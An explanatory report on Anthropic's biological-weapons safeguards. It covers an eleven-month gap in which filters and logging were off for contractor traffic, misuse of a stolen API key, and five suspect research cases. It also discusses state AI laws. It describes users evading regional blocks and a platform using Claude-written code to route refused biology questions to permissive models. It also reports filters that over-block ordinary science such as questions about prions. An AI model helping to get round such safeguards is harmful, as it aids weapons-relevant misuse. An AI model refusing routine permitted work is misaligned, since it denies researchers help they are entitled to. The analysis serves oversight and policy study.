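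Anthropic could also answer part of the objection without revealing secrets by publishing the share of traffic that the classifier covers, the number of conversations it flags and the proportion that analysts confirm as dangerous. Those figures would show how often its flags are wrong, but not how many dangerous conversations it misses. In its 2025 account, Anthropic wrote that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave none of these figures.

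## Eleven months without biological filters on contractor traffic

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. Contractors on these platforms talk to Claude and judge its answers to help train Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in its second Risk Report.

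The gap had existed since Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025. That month, Anthropic argued in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that the safeguards met the company's ASL-3 standard, and judged that trusted users were unlikely to misuse their exemptions from the filters. The contractors had much the same freedom as trusted users, but Anthropic had not vetted them.

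### One setting for blocking and logging

The contractors' traffic carried a setting that turned off blocking and was meant only for internal use. A company needs such a setting because employees who test a model's knowledge of biology have to see answers that a filter would normally stop. But the setting also turned off logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to the report, as quoted by The Next Web.

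The setting may have turned off logging along with blocking so that employees' tests wouldn't fill the review queue with alarming conversations that nobody needs to investigate. On the contractor platforms, however, this hid the mistake. If the setting had turned off only the blocking, the classifier would have kept recording dangerous conversations, and an analyst would eventually have asked why Claude had answered them. With logging off too, the platforms produced no flags, just as they would have if none of the 50,000 people using them had ever asked about anything dangerous.

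Engineers often notice a fault because a number suddenly changes. The filters had never worked on these platforms, so the number of flags could not drop. But some of the traffic came from red-teamers, who should have set off the filters regularly. Their total of zero flags was implausible, which was a clue to the fault.

The setting also defeated the plan Anthropic had described in October 2024, in which each layer of protection would catch what the others missed. On the contractor platforms, it both disabled the classifiers and kept their results from the reviewers. Claude could still refuse requests, but a red-teamer's job is to get past refusals.

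### Who vetted the contractors

Outside vendors vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote in the August report that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the threat from known weapons. In a footnote, it said that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That role would also have been excellent cover, because requests for dangerous information were part of the work.

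Anthropic had planned stricter controls. In 2024 it wrote that anyone who needed looser safeguards would go through "enhanced due diligence", an assessment of their trustworthiness and whether their purpose was beneficial. This vetting was meant to make up for the missing filters. There were about five times as many contractors as exempt life sciences users listed by Anthropic in February 2026, but the company later acknowledged that its report that month "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

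Thorough checks on 50,000 people would have been slow and expensive, and probably unnecessary. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with Claude instead of only rating a fixed set of answers, but few would have needed unfiltered answers about dangerous biology. Anthropic could have kept the filters on for most of them and carefully vetted the few whose work required an exemption.

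In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed another security failure on the same platforms. A weakness in a data collection platform had let a few contractors obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks with no biological classifiers blocking requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that the contractors used Mythos Preview for biological weapons and worries more that they collected its answers to train another model.

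The filter gap ended in the same month, so the investigation of the stolen access may have led Anthropic to discover it. The published accounts do not describe how the company found the gap.

### Searching the old conversations

Anthropic could investigate the gap because it had kept transcripts. It instructed another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for harmful biological content in every message people had sent during the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

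| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure** | 757 | No figure given |
| **Deliberate red-teaming** | 378 | 30 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random |
| **Everything else** | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short and it believes an attacker would need help over weeks or months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a critical post on a technology blog, describes the same reasoning but argues that a gap of this length "is not a minor incident regardless of outcome".

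The shortness of the conversations offers only limited reassurance. Contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each with Claude (133 million divided by 50,000), so someone could have spread dozens of questions over many short conversations, each harmless by itself. A search that scores transcripts separately would miss this. Anthropic could look for it by grouping the transcripts by contractor, but the published accounts don't mention such a check. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards protect less well against threats that require only a little guidance.

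The red-teaming transcripts are a bigger weakness. Anthropic itself said a red-teaming job was a plausible way in for an attacker, yet staff read only a small sample of the red-teamers' conversations. If 10 of the 378 flagged transcripts came from someone with bad intentions, and staff drew their sample of 30 from those 378, they would have had about a 43% chance of missing all 10. Reading every transcript would only partly solve the problem, since a malicious red-teamer and an honest one may ask identical questions. Investigators would also have to check whether the questions matched the person's assignment, and perhaps who the person was.

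Sonnet 5 may have missed some dangerous conversations, because Anthropic ran it on what people wrote, and a harmless-looking question can lead to a harmful answer. Anthropic could estimate how much Sonnet 5 missed by counting how many of the red-teaming sessions known to concern biological weapons it flagged. The published accounts include no such figure. The review is good evidence that contractors did not openly and repeatedly ask for help with a biological weapon, but much weaker evidence about a careful person who had a red-teaming job.

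A similar search of customers' conversations might be impossible. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, including for customers whose data it previously did not store. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, about ten months of an eleven-month gap would be unsearchable.

### The corrected risk rating and the repair

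In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as very low. In August it retroactively raised that rating to low, because the filters had been off for tens of thousands of people when it published the February rating. It also rated the current risk as low.

Anthropic had closed the gap before the current rating, so the gap itself cannot explain that rating. But the company wrote that finding the gap had made it think "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely. That inference is sensible, because if a large group of users can go unfiltered for eleven months without anybody noticing, the absence of other known gaps is weak evidence that none exist.

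Two other failures in the same report support this. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic admitted that it had misconfigured the filters for removing certain unwanted documents from its training data, and that nobody had noticed for several generations of models. Models also had unintended internet access in some safety tests, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review. Neither failure involved biological weapons, but in both cases staff wrongly assumed that an existing safeguard was working.

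The size of the change from "very low" to "low" is hard to judge. Mowshowitz doubts that the terms have strict definitions, and considers "low, but not negligible" reasonable for biological risk at present. The correction matters more for showing that Anthropic's February rating depended on an incomplete list of the places where people could use Claude.

Anthropic says it has fixed the issue, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Neither Benzinga nor The Next Web explains how. At a minimum, the company must have turned the filters on for contractors. Anthropic's footnote about attackers getting jobs at vendors refers to the time before April 2026, which suggests the company thinks this route is now harder, whether because of the filters, better vetting or both.

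As part of a broader plan, Anthropic also aims to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. It would keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI systems to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. This might expose a similar mistake sooner if the records include work done through vendors, but the public description of the goal does not mention vendors.

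### What more analysts could have done

More enforcement analysts would not have found the gap by doing their usual work, because the contractor platforms sent them no flagged conversations.

Simple checks on coverage would have been more useful. Engineers could regularly test every product and platform by sending a question the filter should catch, then confirming that the filter blocks it and that reviewers receive a record. They could also compare the number of exchanges on each platform with the number the classifier scored. On the contractor platforms, this would have shown that the classifier had scored none of the 133 million exchanges. If every exemption had been given an owner and an expiry date, someone would have had to justify continuing the exemptions for 50,000 people after a few months.

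Attacks on the filters would not have revealed the problem either, because Anthropic's bounty hunters and the automated attacker it tested in 2026 try to get past a classifier that is running. Mowshowitz remarks that there would be a good chance that someone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers had gone around them instead.

Analysts could still have helped in less direct ways. An analyst who knew about the biological red-teaming might have wondered why it never appeared in the review queue. After the discovery, people with scientific training were needed to read the 62 remaining transcripts and recognise the dual-use ones. The three weapons analysts Anthropic advertised for in July would do this kind of work, and would also run and automate monitoring. That could include checking what the monitoring covers, but the advertisements do not list this as a duty.

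Anthropic closed the gap about three months before it published those advertisements, so it presumably knew about the failure when it wrote them. However, neither the advertisements nor the coverage of the Risk Report says that the gap prompted the recruitment, and Anthropic had been advertising similar jobs since February 2025.

### Reactions to the disclosure

Most news coverage of the report led with topics other than the filter gap. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) focused on an unreleased model and on the higher risk rating for misalignment, which roughly means a model acting against its developers' intentions. The Next Web considered the filter gap the most serious matter in the document. There is a good case for that view, because the gap was an actual failure of a safeguard on which Anthropic's biological rating depended. Anthropic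 had raised the misalignment rating as a precaution and thought its arguments probably still supported the old one.

Mowshowitz criticised how long such mistakes last at Anthropic and how many people they affect, but thought the company was right to worry most about similar gaps it had not found. He was still a "big fan" of the report because it revealed embarrassing failures that Anthropic could have kept quiet. The number of mistakes was no worse than he had expected, so he found the report mildly reassuring overall, provided Anthropic was not withholding worse ones. Aaron Scher, whom Mowshowitz quotes on the training-data failure, also praised the disclosure but called the failure "not the kind of organizational competence that survives superintelligence".

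Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The Next Web reported that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The disclosure makes Anthropic look worse than companies that may have similar problems but have not found or disclosed them.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check Anthropic's account of the gap. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, but it did not request one for the August report. METR reviewed part of that report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's arguments about misalignment, using only the internal version of the report. It did not cover the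 biological section, so the finding that nobody clearly misused the unfiltered access still rests on Anthropic's own search.

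## Five cases of suspect biological research on Claude

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The cases appear in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before.

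Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. It calls them working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. But it says they had bypassed the controls that block access to Claude from unsupported regions, and had tried to obscure the purpose of their research.

Four of the cases date from May 2026, two months before Anthropic advertised for three weapons analysts and a threat intelligence manager. Nobody hired through those advertisements could have worked on the original investigations. Anthropic does not mention the recruitment in its account of the cases, so it is unclear whether the cases influenced its decision to recruit.

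| Research | Claude model | What the filters did | Claude's help, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chikungunya grant** | Not named | Blocked every exchange about the application | None with the application, but some later editing and programming |
| **Avian influenza plan** | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models | Limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design |
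| **Orthopoxvirus grant** | Opus 5 | Let the request through | A complete draft in about an hour |
| **Venom peptide collection** | Not named | Let most of the work through | Help with building the collection and designing new molecules |
| **Redesigned toxins** | Not named | Let most of the work through | Help with several research projects and their progress reports |

### The chikungunya grant

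In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The scientists wanted to study changes that would help the chikungunya virus spread and evade the immune system. Mosquitoes carry this virus, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The disease has no licensed treatment, and because the virus circulates naturally, a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak.

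Anthropic accepts that similar research could lead to better vaccines and treatments. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, but that such work at a military institution was concerning (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

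After the filter blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Many of the customers were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers knew that these customers disliked having their requests blocked, and arranged for another company's model to receive the questions Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which model received the chikungunya request or whether it answered.

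Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told governments and the other affected AI companies what it had found. The operator regained access within days and was developing the platform again under new identities within weeks. Its customers were still reaching Claude through businesses whose conversations Anthropic does not store.

Claude wrote much of the software that diverted biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer had presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. A biology filter is unlikely to flag a programming task. Claude also edited documents about the virus research, which described the work in more reassuring terms than the grant application had. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. In September, it was still banning accounts as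 it found them.

The bans therefore delayed the operator very little. The investigation was more useful for revealing a whole group of customers and a method of avoiding refusals that other AI companies could look for.

### The avian influenza plan

Anthropic found a second virologist that month, working outside the United States, who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. It does not explain how it found the researcher, who was studying how a highly pathogenic bird flu virus adapts to mammals and how it causes severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. About half of the people with confirmed infections have died. The virus does not yet spread efficiently between people, but a version that did could cause a pandemic because almost nobody is immune.

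Knowing which genetic changes are dangerous could help health authorities recognise such a version early if it arose naturally, and the researcher appeared to work at a credible institution. But the plan involved engineering changes linked to adaptation and airborne spread, then testing the results in animals. Labels in the data suggested that the research group probably had samples of the virus. A laboratory accident could be disastrous even if everyone involved had good intentions.

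Gounder writes that the scientist spent weeks trying to turn the virus into a strain "better suited to spreading between people". Her claim goes further than Anthropic's account of a plan in its very early phases and experiments on animals. Claude helped the researcher design studies, analyse data, decide which experiments to do first and write up the work.

Anthropic treats this case as a success for its filters. The filters block this kind of research on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic withdrew that model, Haiku 4.5. The company estimates that these models gave limited help, far less than a stronger model would have. This estimate is plausible for an expert, although novices in Anthropic's planning trial scored higher with Sonnet 4 than with the internet alone.

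But the filters merely shifted the work to models with weaker safeguards, where it continued for weeks until Anthropic noticed. That shift limits the danger only while the least protected models remain poor at biology, and small models are improving too. A future version of Haiku could be as capable as the models that Anthropic now protects, so the company will have to keep extending its filters to cheaper models.

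### The orthopoxvirus grant

The orthopoxviruses include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. A customer used Claude to write a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. The research aimed to identify genes that the virus uses to disable part of the immune system, and to confirm that removing one of them made the virus less harmful to mice.

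The stated goal was to weaken a virus, and weakened viruses can serve as vaccines. But someone who knows which gene makes a virus dangerous also knows which one to preserve, strengthen or transfer to another virus. Anthropic's filter let the work through because the work was dual-use and explicitly focused on weakening the virus.

The account seems to have drawn more attention than the biology. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. It also had links to accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic says it banned the accounts in all five cases, but it gives no date for this one. This case probably happened after May, because the customer used Opus 5, and Opus 4.8 was still Anthropic's next most capable model when it launched Fable 5 in June.

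Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application in about an hour. It supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses, statistical plans and fallback plans. Choosing a hypothesis and designing experiments are scientific work, so this was more than the clerical help in the influenza case. However, Anthropic does not estimate the uplift, and a laboratory that already handles live orthopoxviruses presumably has people who could write such an application.

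Anthropic relies on Opus 5 as the safer substitute when a filter blocks a biology question to Fable 5, but the orthopoxvirus case suggests that Opus 5 is still useful for research.

### The venom peptide collection and the redesigned toxins

The last two cases involved substances that cannot spread from person to person, so they could not cause a pandemic. Many toxins also have medical uses. Botulinum toxin, which several countries investigated as a weapon, is the active ingredient of Botox, and doctors use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines and muscle spasticity.

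One researcher used Claude to compile a collection of peptides (small protein-like molecules) from the venoms of many kinds of animal, then built a system for designing improved versions. The stated purpose was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but some of the molecules acted on targets involved in paralysis rather than pain. These molecules came from toxins subject to export controls under the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that tries to stop the spread of materials for chemical and biological weapons. The state supported the research, and international assessments had raised concerns about work on this class of toxins in that location, including the use of AI for weapons.

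Anthropic also mentions that the researcher cited articles about the dual use of protein design. This is weak evidence of anything sinister, because a conscientious scientist would read and cite the same articles. The official concerns about the location matter more, although they apply equally to any innocent colleague working on the same toxins there.

In the other case, a researcher was redesigning several toxins by computer for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus that the World Health Organization considers a priority because it could cause an epidemic. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep its descriptions of these two subjects vague.

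That instruction is the most suspicious detail in either case, but it may have had little to do with Anthropic, since the researcher had evidently revealed enough for investigators to work out what the reports left out. The instruction would have hidden the details from the reports' readers, which a weapons programme or a scientist worried about rivals or leaks might want.

The filters hardly interfered with either project because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were professionals working on new compounds. Anthropic banned both accounts in May because the users were in unsupported regions.

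Anthropic can ban a user based on location without deciding what the research was for. If a university in a supported country had asked Claude for the same help, the regional rule would not have applied, and an analyst would have had to decide whether a project to design painkillers broke the Usage Policy because some of the molecules might paralyse people.

### Whether the research served weapons programmes

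Some reactions went further than Anthropic's conclusion. Volz wrote in The New York Times that the company had disrupted "several potential plots". Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported fears about bad actors covertly using AI to build pathogens.

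Weber and Monarez both reviewed the report before publication, but Volz does not say whether they saw the underlying conversations. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are linked to significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls, but says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

The experts Gounder consulted were more cautious. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that all the pathogens in the report are current threats to public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. He said the US military also sponsors research on infectious diseases that could harm its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations, the source of funding, and whether the country had an active programme.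 A company that sees only conversations and account details has little of this information unless the user provides it.

Koblentz thinks evading Anthropic's controls could indicate a wish for secrecy, but could also mean the scientists simply wanted the best tools. Another expert, speaking anonymously, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help their counterparts in the United States and Europe get.

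The innocent explanation is stronger than it may appear, because anyone who uses Claude in an unsupported region has to get round the restrictions, whatever they are working on. If one in 35 such projects served a weapons programme and all 35 had to evade the controls, learning that a particular project had done so would leave the chance at one in 35. Evasion helps to identify a weapons project only when someone hides more than they need to for access.

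Anthropic also searched more broadly, reviewing 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not publish the number of dual-use projects. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity and left out that most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic presents the cases in its report as unusually notable, so the five do not represent what scientists in those countries normally ask Claude.

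Even a thorough investigation of the scientists might not reveal whether their research is meant for a weapon. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because their superiors had not told them the programme's purpose. A scientist in a similar position today could describe a project to Claude honestly and still be contributing to a weapon.

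Anthropic also argues that openly malicious requests tend to come from less sophisticated people, since a capable attacker would make the work look beneficial. This is a sensible warning against relying on appearances, but it could mislead investigators. If they treat a harmless-looking conversation as a sign of skilful deception, they can't clear an innocent researcher from conversations alone. They need other evidence, such as the researcher's institution, the funding or the samples in the institution's freezers.

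### Trusted access, identity checks and data retention

Anthropic concludes that a filter alone cannot solve this problem because it cannot detect a user's intent. If a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer type the same words, the filter will either block both or allow both, however it is trained.

The company therefore wants information from outside the conversation. It argues that trusted access programmes, which give vetted users abilities withheld from the public, are the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological capabilities. Anthropic also wants to use information about accounts and institutions to check that users are legitimate, and to keep enough data to recognise misuse.

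Anthropic's main scheme for biologists is the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, participants can use Claude Mythos 5.1 with biological safeguards suited to professional research, while all other safeguards stay in place. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, but only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1.

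OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is similar. It is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. Before granting access, OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. Checking the institution makes sense given Biopreparat, because an individual scientist may not know what a project is for. It also puts small laboratories at a disadvantage, because they may be as careful as large organisations but less able to document their controls.

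Anthropic uses lighter checks where the risk is lower. In August, it offered 10,000 free or discounted places on a subscription plan for scientists. Applicants must lead a research group at an academic or non-profit institution, and once verified, they can add other members of their laboratory. Anthropic therefore relies on the head of the laboratory to know who else should have access. A separate scheme gives researchers credits worth up to $50,000 per project, and Anthropic's published rules require a biosecurity assessment of each application.

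Anthropic needs to store conversations because a single message rarely reveals much. The influenza researcher's plan emerged over thousands of messages, and in the chikungunya case some users reached Claude through services that left Anthropic nothing to review. In June, Anthropic announced a 30-day retention rule covering all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability.

These measures would have made less difference to the five cases than Anthropic's conclusion suggests. None of the scientists used a Fable or Mythos model, so the new retention rule would not have covered their conversations. The strongest model Anthropic names in the five cases is Opus 5, and in August the company was still directing biologists and chemists to Opus models. Anthropic presumably reasons that Opus provides less uplift and that blocking it too would harm much good research. But if intent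 cannot be read from a conversation, the same problem arises with any model useful to a weapons developer. Anthropic has chosen how much unverified use it will tolerate, and it will have to revisit that choice as Opus improves.

Vetting can also fail, as it did with the contractors on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. A reseller could get access through an approved organisation, much as the chikungunya platform's customers reached Claude through other businesses.

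### The cost to legitimate researchers

Anthropic's filters have caught a lot of ordinary science. When Fable 5 came out, Silicon Canals reported that asking it what a prion is sent the question to a weaker model. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases, and any biology student might ask about them. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

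The company said in June that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions did not involve a switch to another model. That average includes programmers, lawyers and others who never mention biology, so it is a poor guide to a biologist's experience. Users who are switched still get an answer, which is better than a refusal. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test questions or sent them to the weaker model.

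Anthropic made the filters so broad for two reasons. It was worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with high-risk research, and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted an experimental property of a virus used in gene therapy more accurately than specialised protein models did. That ability is valuable to medicine but worrying if misused, so a narrow filter aimed at known weapons would not have covered it.

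Professional biology remained restricted even after Anthropic narrowed the filter in August. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Such restrictions most hinder people who cannot join a trusted access programme. A virologist studying bird flu in an unsupported country has no legitimate way to use Claude, but may have the greatest need for such a tool because outbreaks there threaten everybody.

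Weber considers that an acceptable drawback. He told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and that only trusted researchers should have access to AI tools this capable in biology. If he is right about those programmes, even a little help could do great damage. But judging by Anthropic's own search, most of the researchers a country-wide ban would exclude are doing ordinary science.

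Refusals can create a security problem too. The chikungunya platform sent questions to more permissive models partly because its customers found Claude's refusals frustrating. If honest researchers move to a service with weaker safeguards, its developers gain customers and a reason to improve it, and Anthropic can no longer monitor the dishonest researchers who also use that service. A filter that blocked harmless work less often would reduce demand for such services, though it would not deter somebody who wanted help with a weapon.

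### The cost to privacy

A company that keeps conversations to catch misuse also keeps the unpublished results, drug designs and grant applications in them. Anthropic promises to record every time an employee views data kept under its 30-day rule, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators of Fable 5 still withheld their proprietary test questions because of the new policy.

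The September report gives scientists another reason to be careful. Anthropic writes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to Claude, and that these can help governments understand and prepare for biological threats. It had already shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with government authorities. Helping governments prepare is a strong argument for retention if the researcher is developing a weapon, but if not, a private company has read confidential scientific work and may have passed some of it to a foreign state. Anthropic recognised part of this danger when it withheld the scientists' names because identifying them could expose them to harm.

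Anthropic has since offered business customers a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers store the data on cloud systems they control, and by default their own staff carry out any human review. Anthropic says this gives customers the same privacy as keeping no data, while still letting the company detect and respond to misuse. The system was due to roll out in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, which considerably relaxed the rule Anthropic had announced in June.

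This arrangement should work well for a pharmaceutical company that wants to catch a rogue employee, but less well if the customer is the problem. The operator of the chikungunya platform was unlikely to report its own users, and a careless business that unknowingly supplied such a platform might not recognise a dangerous request. Much therefore depends on how strictly Anthropic screens customers for eligibility, and on how much its automatic systems can detect without an analyst reading the conversation.

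Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic has struck the right balance. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes a social media user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". This is largely true of the five cases, because the secrecy that protects the scientists also prevents anyone from checking what they were doing. The governments that received Anthropic's findings may be able to investigate further, but they have their own reasons to suspect rival states.

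John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised a broader objection in ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). He said that AI companies are in the uncomfortable position of making value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them but, as Gounder reports, stressed that it had done both voluntarily.

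## What the law requires and who checks the company

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models, but none requires a company to employ weapons analysts. The laws mainly require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A company whose plan promises expert review of suspicious conversations may have to provide it, but it can choose not to make that promise. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to a rule about staff.

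### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do so, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law therefore covers nuclear and radiological weapons, for which Anthropic's RSP has no threshold, but its list of weapons does not include explosives.

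The definition excludes information that people can find in a substantially similar form without an AI model. This exclusion resembles uplift, but it will be hard to apply. If a model gathers twenty scattered public facts into one correct procedure, lawyers could argue about whether the result is "substantially similar" to its sources. Coaching is easier to classify because no public source responds to a particular novice's failed experiment.

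A large developer's plan must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers and how it makes sure staff follow the plan. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the plan. That maximum is less than the combined annual pay for the four weapons-risk jobs Anthropic advertised in July 2026.

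Anthropic's plan under SB 53 is its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's summary of it lists evaluations, safeguards, model weight protection and incident response, but no commitment on staffing. The RSP is voluntary, so the attorney general could not fine Anthropic simply for breaking it. But SB 53 forbids a company from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

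Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law does not require developers to reduce the risks they find. That is slightly too strong, since a developer must do whatever its own plan promises. But the law sets no minimum for those promises, so a cautious company might promise as little as possible. A company can also weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

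The incident-reporting rules also would not cover most of what a weapons analyst finds. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but weapons misuse meets the definition only if harm has occurred. An analyst who caught a customer planning an attack would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state. Neither the five cases of suspect biological research nor the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters appears to meet the definition, so the public knows about them because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

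Under SB 53, a developer may not punish employees responsible for managing these risks for telling the authorities about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections probably cover Anthropic's weapons analysts, but the law refers to employees, so it may not protect people who work for an outside vendor.

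### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the thresholds for computing power and revenue match California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois definitions, which include CBRN weapons, closely track those of New York and California, so the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk are probably very similar.

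New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The law firm Davis Polk reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. Large developers will help pay for the office, so New York could hire its own specialists, though the act's summaries don't mention a requirement to do so.

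Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first of the three laws to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, nine days before Axios reported on Anthropic's job openings. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit requirement as a move from disclosure to verification.

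The details below come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version Pritzker signed. Audits start in 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

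The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". This is the closest any of the state laws comes to a rule on staffing, but it concerns whether someone senior is in charge and has enough authority. A company could meet it with one such executive and still have too few analysts to read the flagged conversations.

Auditors must also have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, but they are not required to have access to weapons specialists. An auditor without weapons expertise could find that a filter was off on a platform where the company had promised to run it, but would need that expertise to judge whether an analyst was right to clear a virologist's account. The audit could therefore work well for checking whether Anthropic follows its procedures but poorly for assessing the quality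 of its decisions.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Its preamble mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the possibility that AI makes weapons easier to develop. Anthropic has signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that gives developers a way to show they comply with the Act.

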